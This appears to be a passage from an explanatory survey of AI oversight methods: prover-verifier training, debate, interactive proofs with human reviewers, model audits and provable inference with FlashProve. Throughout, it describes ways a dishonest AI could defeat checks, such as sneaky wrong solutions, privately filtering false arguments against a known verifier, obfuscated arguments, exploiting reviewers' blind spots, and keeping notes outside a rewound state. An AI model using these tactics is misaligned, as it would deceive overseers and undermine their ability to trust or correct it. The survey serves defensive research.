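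The researchers then trained the model to play two roles. It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that did the same. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, so the model had to make subtler mistakes in the sneaky role. For example, it would translate a word problem into the wrong equation and then solve that equation correctly.

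By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had solved far fewer problems. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to spot, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

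The relative size of the verifier made a big difference:

- Training worked well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power.
- With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak solutions that were hard to follow.
- With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of the same size can easily predict its mistakes.

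They could not rule out that better settings would have fixed the last two cases. But if the lower limit is real, an overseer could not keep relying on one small trusted verifier while the models it checks keep growing.

The researchers also attacked the verifiers with new provers. After the first round, none of their three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the attacks still worked through most of the five rounds against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power. In one attack, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and counted the attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The same kind of reward that improves a self-proving model can therefore teach a model to exploit a trained verifier's mistakes.

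### Guarantees against every prover

Kirchner and colleagues use "soundness" to mean resistance to provers like the one they trained, and in practice they measure it against a limited set of attacks. This is much weaker than the soundness of sum-check, and the difference matters most when the AI is trying to get a particular false claim accepted.

Suppose a trained verifier lets through 1% of false arguments. An AI that has a copy of the verifier, or can predict it well, could write a thousand false arguments in private and submit one of the ten or so that would pass. Drafting many answers in private does not help against sum-check, because its verifier picks the random numbers only after the AI has sent its answer.

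Averages are still useful when the prover is fallible but not hostile. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had language models question each other without special training. The prover gives an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

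With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system reported answers to 77% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of those answers, 84.2% were correct, about 30 percentage points higher than for the rest. A stricter pair of GPT-5.4 models reported answers to only 43% of the questions, but 97.6% of these were correct. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, this accuracy gap sometimes disappeared with weaker pairs, and accepted answers could even be less accurate than rejected ones. A verifier still gives verdicts on questions that are too hard for it, and an overseer cannot tell from a single verdict that it is worthless.

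A person can be the verifier and still have a guarantee against every prover, but only under demanding conditions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a bound on the chance that a person accepts a false claim, however the AI answers. The bound requires knowing how often a check can miss a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake while checking. In one example, a conference organiser tests an AI's schedule by checking a randomly chosen requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once.

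If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 459 random checks to be 99% sure of finding it, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. Sum-check does better because polynomials spread a single error across almost every point, so checking one random point is almost certain to find it.

Human mistakes also limit how long a review can be, because the protocol rejects a claim as soon as a check fails. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and the AI always answers adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a 36% chance of passing 50 checks. Several small checks can still work better than one large one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate that, for checking the product of two large tables of numbers, five quick randomised tests would meet their targets but multiplying the tables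 by hand would not. However, they had to assume how tiring each task is, and their experiments used language models in place of people.

### Auditing an average

A guarantee that holds against every prover can still describe only a model's average behaviour. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study claims such as "this model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests". An auditor could test the model without its owner's help, but every answer may need an expensive human judgement.

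In the simplest protocol they describe, the auditor picks a random sample of test requests. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports a verdict on each answer. The auditor checks that the verdicts match the claimed rate of harmful answers, then re-examines a small random selection. If the sample contains 10,000 requests and the owner understates the rate in that sample by one percentage point, at least 100 verdicts must be false. An auditor who rechecks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

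To detect an error of size *g*, the auditor needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/*g*, while the owner needs a number proportional to 1/*g*². Halving *g* doubles the auditor's work and quadruples the owner's. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. Several auditors can also reuse the owner's work. For instance, a future lottery draw could determine the sample, so that nobody can choose convenient requests.

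The protocol depends on the auditor and the owner agreeing about which answers are harmful. If they disagree about 3% of answers, the protocol can detect only errors larger than about six percentage points. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of work by either side would make it possible to detect errors below roughly that threshold, because the auditor cannot distinguish a false report from an honest difference of opinion.

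Even a perfect audit would not show the officer whether a particular answer is harmful. Its guarantee also applies only to requests like those in the sample. If the audit uses artificial requests, somebody has to establish separately that they resemble real ones, and rare kinds of request are especially easy to misrepresent. Any update to the model also requires a new audit.

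## Checking claims that depend on human judgement

Suppose the electricity company asks an AI to draft a supply contract with 10,000 clauses. The AI claims the contract is sound, meaning an expert lawyer would accept every clause. At five minutes per clause, a lawyer would need more than 800 hours to check this, but the safety officer wants an answer within about a week.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a long contract as its example because small details in contracts can matter a great deal. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The paper considers contract review as a training task, where a lawyer would have to read a whole contract to produce one training example.

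Sum-check does not work here because it ends with the verifier evaluating a formula at a random point, and nobody has a formula for the lawyer's opinion. The lawyer can say whether clause 6 is acceptable, but cannot give an answer for a point that does not correspond to any clause.

### The expert as an oracle

Computer scientists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Formally, the oracle is a function that takes a piece of text and returns 0 or 1, and each question to it counts as one step. A web search, a laboratory test or a camera can also serve as an oracle.

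Both the AI and the verifier can consult the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the AI does this by predicting the lawyer's answer from what it has learned about human judgement, whereas a real lawyer has to read the clause each time the verifier asks. The amount of human work therefore depends on how many questions the verifier asks.

A proof system relativises if it remains complete and sound whatever oracle the two parties can consult. IP = PSPACE, the theorem about how much a single prover can prove, does not relativise. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, as saying that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team argues this because people are the final judges of most AI work, and nobody can write a person down as a formula. Guan, Kalai and colleagues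 (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that nobody knows what abilities future AI will have, and an oracle can represent any of them.

This rule of thumb has exceptions. A verifier for greatest common divisors needs no human opinion, so its proof system doesn't have to relativise. A real lawyer is also much more predictable than an arbitrary function, since a lawyer who rejects one penalty clause will probably reject a similar one. A proof system could use that regularity if somebody could state it exactly, which nobody can do yet.

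### Why a few questions are not enough in general

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single proof system can substantially reduce the number of questions the verifier must ask the oracle for every computation that consults one. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are random but never change.

Suppose the lawyer would accept every clause of the contract except number 6,204, and one bad clause makes the contract unsound. Any proof system includes a program for the honest prover. A dishonest AI can run this program unchanged but answer every query about clause 6,204 by reporting that the lawyer accepts it. The program then produces exactly the messages it would produce for a perfect contract.

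The officer has to accept those messages when the contract is perfect, because otherwise the system would not be complete. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the lawyer about clause 6,204. If the officer asks about 100 clauses with no information about where the problem is, the AI has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

This attack takes the AI no more computation than an honest proof would, so the theorem also covers systems with only computational soundness, and extra rounds of interaction don't help. For some computations that make *t* queries to the oracle, the number of queries the verifier must make grows in proportion to *t*.

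To get around this, researchers have to make an extra assumption, which can be about a second AI, the verdict, or the oracle.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second AI, the opponent, that tries to refute the first. The lawyer then reads only the clause the opponent points to, instead of all 10,000. If the opponent points to clause 6,204, the lawyer rejects it and the officer turns down the contract. If the opponent points to a clause that the lawyer accepts, the opponent loses.

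Debate can also settle claims with many layers. For example, the AI might claim that, whatever lawsuit the supplier brings, the company has a defence that holds up against any reply. The opponent chooses the lawsuit, the AI chooses the defence, the opponent chooses the reply, and the lawyer judges only the final position. Irving and his co-authors proved that such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. Debate relativises, meaning that their proof works for any oracle.

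This method relies on a strong assumption about the debaters. Chen and colleagues list three parts to it: training has to give both AIs the right incentives, they need equal abilities, and one of them has to tell the truth. If the opponent misses the bad clause or colludes with the first AI, the officer hears no objection and accepts the contract.

The officer may depend on the opponent even more than this suggests. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, people judge debates only during training. Afterwards the two AIs still debate, but without a human judge, and users trust the first AI's output unless the second points out a flaw.

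The 2018 analysis also gave the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption with doubly-efficient debate. If a careful review would take *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps and the verifier about *S* log *T*, ignoring constant factors. For a review of a million steps, log *T* is about 20. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the review is, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

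A version of debate has been proved for judges who may answer the same question differently on different days, and the proof assistant Lean has checked its main theorem. The method requires a written argument that people could, with enough time, check step by step, so an AI cannot use it to defend a correct hunch without such an argument.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a weakness of debate known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that is extremely hard to find, perhaps even for the debater itself.

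Suppose the AI defends the contract with an argument of 1,000 steps, each of which looks fine. The opponent has good reason to reject the conclusion, which suggests that some step is wrong, but it can't identify which. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the officer sided with an opponent whose only objection was "there is a mistake somewhere", any opponent could defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

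Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem when the honest debater can carry out the whole review itself. It can then compare its steps with the dishonest debater's and point to a place where they differ. The method doesn't help if the argument depends on something neither AI can work out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for arguments whose false steps are hard to find. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim. An honest debater needs roughly as much computing power as its opponent. However, this guarantee holds only if small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer, an assumption called stability. An argument that fails if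 any one of 1,000 steps is wrong does not fit this assumption well.

### One prover and a verdict that tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues do without a second AI, but they assume that the computation producing the verdict is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the company's rule for turning 10,000 opinions into a verdict is 1%-robust. The AI can then produce a wrong verdict only by misreporting the lawyer's opinion on more than 100 clauses.

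Their cryptographic protocol would work like this:

1. The AI reviews the whole contract and lists every question with the answer it expects from the lawyer.
2. The AI sends the officer a commitment to the list. This short string fixes all 10,000 entries, and the AI can later reveal any single entry and prove that it belongs to the list.
3. The AI gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed verdict under the company's rule.
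4. The officer picks clauses at random. The AI reveals its entries for them, and the lawyer judges the same clauses.
5. The officer rejects the claim if the lawyer disagrees with any entry.

If the verdict is wrong, each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a false entry. As with the conference schedule, 459 checks are therefore enough to be 99% sure of finding one. At five minutes per clause, the checks take the lawyer about 38 hours instead of 833. A contract with a million clauses would need the same 459 checks, as long as its verdict could also be wrong only if at least 1% of the answers were wrong.

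Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 200 here. A wrong verdict would get past these checks about 13% of the time, and the officer can lower that rate by repeating the procedure.

Without the commitment in step 2, the AI could wait to see which clauses the officer picked, answer honestly about those, and lie about the rest.

Checking a random sample saves the officer almost no work if a single clause can decide the verdict. The AI then has to misreport only one entry out of 10,000, and an officer who wants a 99% chance of finding it has to check 9,900 clauses. Barbara and colleagues proved that this situation is unavoidable in general.

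### Stopping the AI from changing its answers

A commitment gives only computational soundness, because an AI that broke the underlying cryptography could change its list after seeing the officer's choices. Chen and colleagues also describe protocols with statistical soundness.

These claims are simplest to check when every question depends only on the text of the contract. The AI reveals a question and an answer, the lawyer confirms the answer, and an ordinary interactive proof confirms that the question was the right one to ask, so the AI cannot adjust the question or the answer.

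Follow-up questions are harder. Suppose the lawyer's view of clause 12 determines what the officer should ask about clause 40. The AI could wait for the question about clause 40 and then describe clause 12 however suits it. To prevent this, the AI has to send a checksum of its answers at the start, with a separate one for each level of follow-up questions.

A small example shows how a checksum can commit the AI to one list of answers. Seven yes-or-no answers are numbered from 1 to 7, and the checksum is the sum of the numbers of the "yes" answers. If the true answers are "yes" for 1, 3 and 6, the checksum is 10. Changing answer 3 to "no" gives 7, changing answer 2 to "yes" gives 12, and no two single changes give the same total. An AI that can give at most one false answer without being caught is therefore committed to a single list once it has sent the checksum. This involves no cryptography.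 The real checksums use error-correcting codes, which do the same when many answers may be false.

Chen and colleagues compare their four protocols as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors. A false claim passes a statistically sound protocol with probability at most 2⁻ᵟ, where the officer chooses δ. *D* is the number of steps in the computation that must run in sequence, and *d* is the number of levels of questions.

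| What the protocol requires | Soundness | Human judgements | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust verdict, no follow-up questions | Statistical | Proportional to δ/ε | Proportional to *D* |
| Robust verdict, follow-up questions allowed | Statistical | Proportional to δ*d*/ε | Proportional to *dD* |
| Robust verdict, follow-up questions allowed | Computational | Proportional to 1/ε | A fixed number |
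| An oracle that is a low-degree polynomial | Computational | 1 | Grows with the logarithm of the input's length |

In the statistically sound protocols, a longer contract means no extra work for the lawyer but more for the officer's computer, partly because the checksums get longer.

Guan and colleagues found a simpler way to stop the AI from adapting its answers. An officer who runs the AI on their own computer can save its state after it has finished the review. The officer asks about clause 12, restores the saved state, and then asks about clause 40. The AI answers each question without knowing what else the officer has asked, so its answers are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. This gives statistical soundness without cryptography. The number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε, even with follow-up questions.

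They tested the method on verdicts that combined up to 67 million answers from a small image classifier, which guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier needed a median of about 76 of those answers to keep the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a trillion. The contract would need far more answers. If each answer works as an independent spot check, 76 are enough only when the verdict can tolerate about 30% of the answers being wrong. A tolerance of 1% would require about 2,760 for the same certainty.

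Rewinding also requires complete control of the AI. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere that the officer does not restore, such as in a file on another server. A company that uses an AI over the internet cannot rewind it unless the supplier allows this.

### Oracles with extra structure

The last protocol in the table needs only one question because it makes an assumption about the oracle rather than about the verdict. Suppose a database holds 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1. The formula 3 + 2*x* gives both entries, and at *x* = 6 it gives 15. If the AI claims the second entry is 6, its formula is 3 + 3*x*, which gives 21 at *x* = 6. As in sum-check, checking one random point is almost certain to expose a false entry.

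Any database can be turned into such a formula, but somebody trustworthy has to compute its value at the random point. Nobody does this for the whole web, and a lawyer cannot do it for their own opinions. Chen and colleagues describe this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate, which might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

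*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) assumes that the oracle signs its answers. If the lawyer digitally signs every opinion, the AI can prove that it holds signed opinions that lead to the verdict, and the officer does not have to ask the lawyer anything. This works for verdicts that depend on a single clause. It can also keep the contract secret from the officer, which the paper proves is impossible in general without such signatures.

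But the lawyer first has to judge and sign all 10,000 clauses, so the method saves time for the officer but not for the lawyer. It suits cases where answers take little effort to produce, such as a database on trusted hardware, or where many people want to check the same review. The officer also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key safe.

### Whether real verdicts are robust

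Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. If a task is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority view.

This seems unlikely to help with the contract. A clause that lets the supplier cancel without notice makes the contract bad, however good the other 9,999 clauses are. The verdict would depend on that clause even if the lawyer were reliable.

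Asking more people makes random checking less effective. Suppose five lawyers judge every clause and the majority decides. The verdict then depends on 50,000 answers, and changing three of them can overturn it. Those three are 0.006% of the answers, compared with 0.01% when one lawyer judged each clause, so the officer would need more random checks than before. Chen and colleagues leave open whether anyone can turn the idea of redundancy into a theorem.

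Redundancy corrects for careless slips, but only if the lawyers make them independently. If a recent court ruling made a standard phrase unenforceable and none of the five lawyers has heard of it, all five will accept the phrase wherever it appears. An AI that is good at predicting lawyers could look for such blind spots and exploit them. Its proof would be valid, since it is about what the lawyers would say, but the company would still have a bad contract. Debate has the same problem if the opponent cannot make the lawyer see the mistake.

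Judging clauses one at a time may also be difficult. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on people who question a language model, cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A lawyer who sees clause 40 without the definitions in clause 2 is in a similar position.

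Robustness is much more plausible for averages. Suppose an AI has answered 10,000 customers and the company wants at least 95% of the replies to be polite. If only 90% are, the AI has to misreport 500 replies to meet the target, and 90 random checks would miss this less than 1% of the time. If 94.9% are polite, it has to misreport only ten, and the officer would need about 4,600 checks to be as sure of catching it. A rule with a cut-off therefore can't meet the definition by Chen and colleagues, which requires robustness for every input. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input in question, so their guarantee covers the 90% case but not the borderline one, a limit most companies could accept.

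Training may be another good use because it can still work with an occasional wrong label, whereas a company that signs a bad contract is bound by it.

For the contract itself, the officer could combine full reading with sampling. If 300 clauses deal with payment, liability and termination, the lawyer could read all of those and a random 459 of the rest in about 63 hours. The weak point is the choice of the 300, because an AI trying to hide a harmful provision would put it elsewhere, perhaps in a definition. A second AI could search for such clauses. It would be useful even if it were untrustworthy, because the lawyer reads whatever it finds, but a search that found nothing would not show that the contract was safe.

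An honest AI can fail these checks too. The protocol rejects a claim after a single mismatch, which may occur because the AI predicted the lawyer's view wrongly or because the lawyer's view was different that day. If the two disagree about one clause in 1,000, an honest AI passes all 459 checks only 63% of the time. If they disagree about one in 50, it passes less than once in 10,000 attempts. The officer could allow a few mismatches, but a dishonest AI could exploit that. Audits of a model's average behaviour have the same limitation.

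A more basic restriction is that Chen and colleagues assume the officer has the review procedure and lacks only the time to carry it out. This is reasonable for a contract, because a law firm can write down what to ask about each clause and how to combine the answers. But there may be no procedure to write down for a task that nobody knows how to do, such as judging a new kind of scientific strategy. Chen and colleagues list this case as an open problem, and it is the one that matters most if AI becomes much more capable than people.

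### Reviewers who tire or make mistakes

The protocols of Chen and colleagues treat the lawyer's opinion as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead study cases where there is a correct answer and the person checking it may get it wrong. Earlier work from 2025 by Baotong Zhang and João Sedoc also treated a conversation with a language model as an interactive proof, but assumed an ideal verifier.

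Suppose a false claim has a 1% chance of failing a check that the reviewer does correctly, and the reviewer does 90% of checks correctly. In the worst case, every check done incorrectly lets the claim through. The chance of catching a false claim then falls from 1% to 0.9% per check, and the officer needs slightly more checks, 510 instead of 459, to keep the risk of accepting it below 1%.

Reviewer mistakes affect true claims much more, because a single mistake can cause a true claim to be rejected. For a true claim to pass all 459 checks nine times out of ten, the reviewer can make no more than about one mistake in 4,400 checks, even if the AI answers every question perfectly. Few people stay that careful over 38 hours of checking.

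Tiredness limits how long a review can usefully be. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a correct check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer is 98.5% reliable at first but becomes 0.1 percentage points less reliable with each check. To accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the review must have between 2 and 11 checks. One check gives too little evidence, and twelve carry too high a risk of a slip. This review can be short because each check is strong, whereas the officer needs hundreds of spot checks on a long contract because each one is weak.

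Reviewers will also want to follow up anything that looks suspicious. They can do so without losing the guarantee, as long as every round has a fixed chance of being a random check. If that chance is one half, the review needs about twice as many rounds, because only the random checks count towards the guarantee.

The reviewer's reliability is the hardest figure to establish because it has to hold for anything the AI might write, including accurate answers laid out so that people misread them. An average error rate from a study with volunteers would not show this. Zhang and colleagues' test with models illustrates the difference. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, using its own judgement instead of prescribed checks, accepted 6% of them. The figure was 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller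 model, although the difference could be chance. These rates cover only two ways of deceiving one verifier, and an AI trying to get a particular contract approved could look for others.

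## Proving which model produced an output

What the safety officer learns from an audit or a lawyer's spot checks applies only to the model that was checked. Suppose the officer approves a model run by an outside supplier, and the electricity company's engineers start asking it about the grid. The approval is worthless if a different model answers. The supplier might switch to a cheaper model to save money, or an intruder on its server might alter the replies. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users cannot reliably tell from the replies alone, because a substitute may also write well. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), mentions the opposite trick, in which a company secretly uses a more expensive model to get better test results.

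Inference means running a trained model to get an output. Provable inference adds a cryptographic proof that the output came from a particular committed model.

### From weights to a proof

A toy model with four weights can illustrate the steps. It takes two numbers and outputs "yes" or "no", whichever has the higher score. The weights for "yes" are 2 and −1, and the weights for "no" are 1 and 1.

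1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the four weights, and the officer records it in the approval.
2. The supplier runs the model on the input 3, 2. "Yes" scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4 and "no" scores 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5, so the model answers "no". The supplier keeps every intermediate number.
3. The supplier writes the run as a set of equations, called constraints, such as 2 × 3 = 6. They all hold only if every step was correct.
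4. The supplier produces a SNARK, which shows that it has numbers that satisfy all the constraints and weights that match the commitment.
5. The officer's computer checks the SNARK against the commitment, the input and the answer. It never sees the weights.

Multiplication and addition are easy to turn into constraints, but comparisons are harder. The proof has to show that 5 − 4 is not negative, but the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so −1 is the same as the prime minus one. The supplier therefore writes the difference as, say, eight binary digits, and a constraint *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 forces each digit *b* to be 0 or 1. The true difference, 1, is 00000001. If the supplier claimed that the model had answered "yes", the difference would be −1, which needs 61 digits when the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1 and so doesn't fit in eight.

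Rounding works in a similar way. To show that 47 divided by 10 rounds down to 4, the supplier proves that 47 = 10 × 4 + 7 and that the remainder, 7, is between 0 and 9. A language model also contains steps that rescale lists of numbers or turn scores into proportions. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how to translate such steps for a version of the DeepSeek model.

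A real run has too many constraints to check one by one, so provers such as FlashProve test them in bulk with sum-check. To fit everything into a single message, the prover replaces the verifier's random numbers with the output of a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that looks random. The prover feeds its messages so far into the function and uses the result as the next random number, so it must choose each message before it can compute the number that follows.

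Without a live exchange, a prover can try one message after another until it gets a number that lets it cheat, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success. A common target is 128-bit security, which means that cheating takes roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about 11 trillion years.

Proofs of this kind used to take far too much computation to be practical for large models. Ron Rothblum, writing for the company Succinct, cites estimates that proving a computation with the best general-purpose systems takes ten thousand to a million times as much work as performing it. Specialised systems do much better. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token (a word or fragment of a word) generated by two fairly small models, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3.

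### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main results. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, adds the timings for single requests and batches.

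| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request by itself | About 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

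The prover ran on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and 24 ordinary processor cores. To check a proof, the officer needs only an ordinary processor and a one-time download of about 6.5 MB.

Much of the speed comes from Maverick's design. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters, and FlashProve only has to prove the calculations that took place. It also proves that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one. The weights take up 232 GB, almost three times the chip's memory, so the prover loads them a piece at a time.

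An earlier open-source system, VerInf, also produced a proof for Maverick. Proving 1,000 tokens took about 14.3 hours and produced a 93.6 GB proof, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's. Checking it took another 17.7 hours. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine and proved a somewhat different task, so the times are not directly comparable, but no ordinary user would download 93.6 GB to check one reply.

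The overhead of 72 to 94 times would probably be lower if measured against producing a whole reply. According to 凤凰网, the figure of 72 comes from comparing the time needed to prove 24 requests with the time that vLLM, a standard program for running language models, takes to read the same text. Writing takes more GPU time per token than reading. Proving every request would still be expensive for a supplier, and Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

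### What one proof covers

In FlashProve's main test, each proof covered only the first output token after the prompt. The proof showed that the committed model gave this token the highest score. The figure of 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens the model processed, most of which were in the prompt.

That would be a serious gap, since the approved model could write the first word and a cheaper one the rest. But the researchers also tested proofs that covered every token of the reply, and these took no measurably longer, so an officer should insist on them. A language model can process the prompt and a finished reply together in one pass, which gives scores for the next token at every position. The proof already covers that pass, so the only extra work is comparing each token with the scores. The speed was about 39 tokens a second, counting only those in the reply.

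Three other limits matter more:

- The prompt and reply together can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A supply contract with 10,000 clauses would not come close to fitting.
- The proof applies to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. Many services pick at random among the likely tokens instead. A proof for those would also have to fix the random numbers in advance, or the supplier could keep drawing until it got a reply it liked.
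- The proof is about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ordinary services use rounded decimals, and small differences can change a reply. In one example from the technical report, the ordinary version recommended cooking something for seven minutes and the whole-number version chose eight.

FlashProve generates its proofs after the reply has gone out, so users do not have to wait. An engineer could therefore act on a forged reply before the check fails, and a failed check cannot undo the leak of a secret in a reply. For decisions that can wait, the officer could hold the reply until the proof arrives. Proving and checking one request takes about 75 seconds, which is fast enough for planning next week's maintenance but too slow for responding to an overheating power line.

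*Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that FlashProve's guarantee is computational and depends on a hash function called BLAKE2. If a supplier could find two sets of weights with the same commitment, it could have one approved and use the other to produce answers. The system does not use elliptic curves, a common basis for cryptography that a large quantum computer could break. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects the system to remain secure against quantum computers, though this does not settle whether any hardness assumption will last.

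### The verifier proved in Lean

Anthropic published two programs for checking proofs, a C++ verifier for everyday use and a slower one in Lean. The team also used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean verifier accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

A proof in Lean is an improvement on a proof on paper. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, researchers had Claude formalise one of their own protocols and found an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. They had claimed that the protocol leaked nothing to an honest verifier, but it could leak a negligible amount.

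However, FlashProve exists in three versions: the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that they match. AI wrote the fast code from the Lean version, and nobody has proved the two equivalent. As with the Riemann proof, someone also has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they match the paper in meaning, and here an attacker would benefit from any mismatch. The release includes a visual tool to help with this check.

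This gap affects the officer and the supplier differently. For the officer, who relies on the verifier, the danger is a bug in the C++ code that makes it accept a false proof. The officer can reduce this risk by also running some proofs through the Lean verifier. A bug in the prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could harm the supplier by leaking information about the weights.

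The supplier has another reason for caution, because the formal proof of zero knowledge covers requests proved one at a time, not the batches that give the best speeds. A supplier that wanted the secrecy guaranteed by the formal proof would need about 58 seconds for each request instead of nine.

### Auditing a sample of replies

The company can cut the cost by asking for proofs of only some replies. Suppose the supplier's model answers a million short questions a month, and the officer wants to check 1% of the replies.

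1. Before the month begins, the supplier commits to the weights. The officer checks that the commitment matches the approved model.
2. At the end of the month, the supplier commits to the full list of prompts and replies. The company's software checks that every reply it received is in the list.
3. The officer picks 10,000 entries at random.
4. The supplier proves that the committed model produced each of those replies, token by token.
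5. The officer checks the proofs. A missing proof counts as a failure, because otherwise the supplier could claim a technical fault whenever the sample included a substituted reply.

As with the contract, the supplier has to make the commitment before the sample is drawn. Without the check in step 2, the supplier could commit to a list of genuine replies that it never sent to anyone.

Proving only 1% of the replies would cut the overhead from 72 to 94 times to 0.72 to 0.94 times, so the supplier's GPU costs would nearly double instead of rising almost a hundredfold. At FlashProve's batch speed, one H100 would need about 26 hours for the 10,000 proofs, compared with 108 days for the full million. The proofs would take up 188 GB. Checking them one at a time on 24 threads would take about 47 hours. But one thread checks a proof nearly as fast as 24 do, so a computer with enough memory could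 check 24 proofs at once and finish in under three hours.

Each substituted reply has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the audit misses all *k* substituted replies is about 0.99ᵏ.

| Substituted replies in the month | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 459 | 99% |
| 688 | 99.9% |

The figure of 459 is the same as in the lawyer's spot checks, but here it is less than one reply in 2,000. To save money, a supplier would have to substitute far more replies than that, and would almost certainly get caught. An intruder who needs to alter only one reply, such as an instruction to close a particular switch, would escape detection 99% of the time. The officer should therefore require proofs of all replies that could cause serious harm and sample the rest.

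Mismatches that don't involve cheating would weaken the audit. Suppose the supplier serves the ordinary version of the model, and 1% of its replies differ from those of the whole-number version. The audit would then produce about 100 failures even if the supplier never cheated, and that number could easily be 20 higher or lower by chance. The officer would notice a problem only after roughly 3,000 substitutions. The simplest remedy is for the supplier to serve the same version that it can prove.

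### Hardware attestation and recomputation

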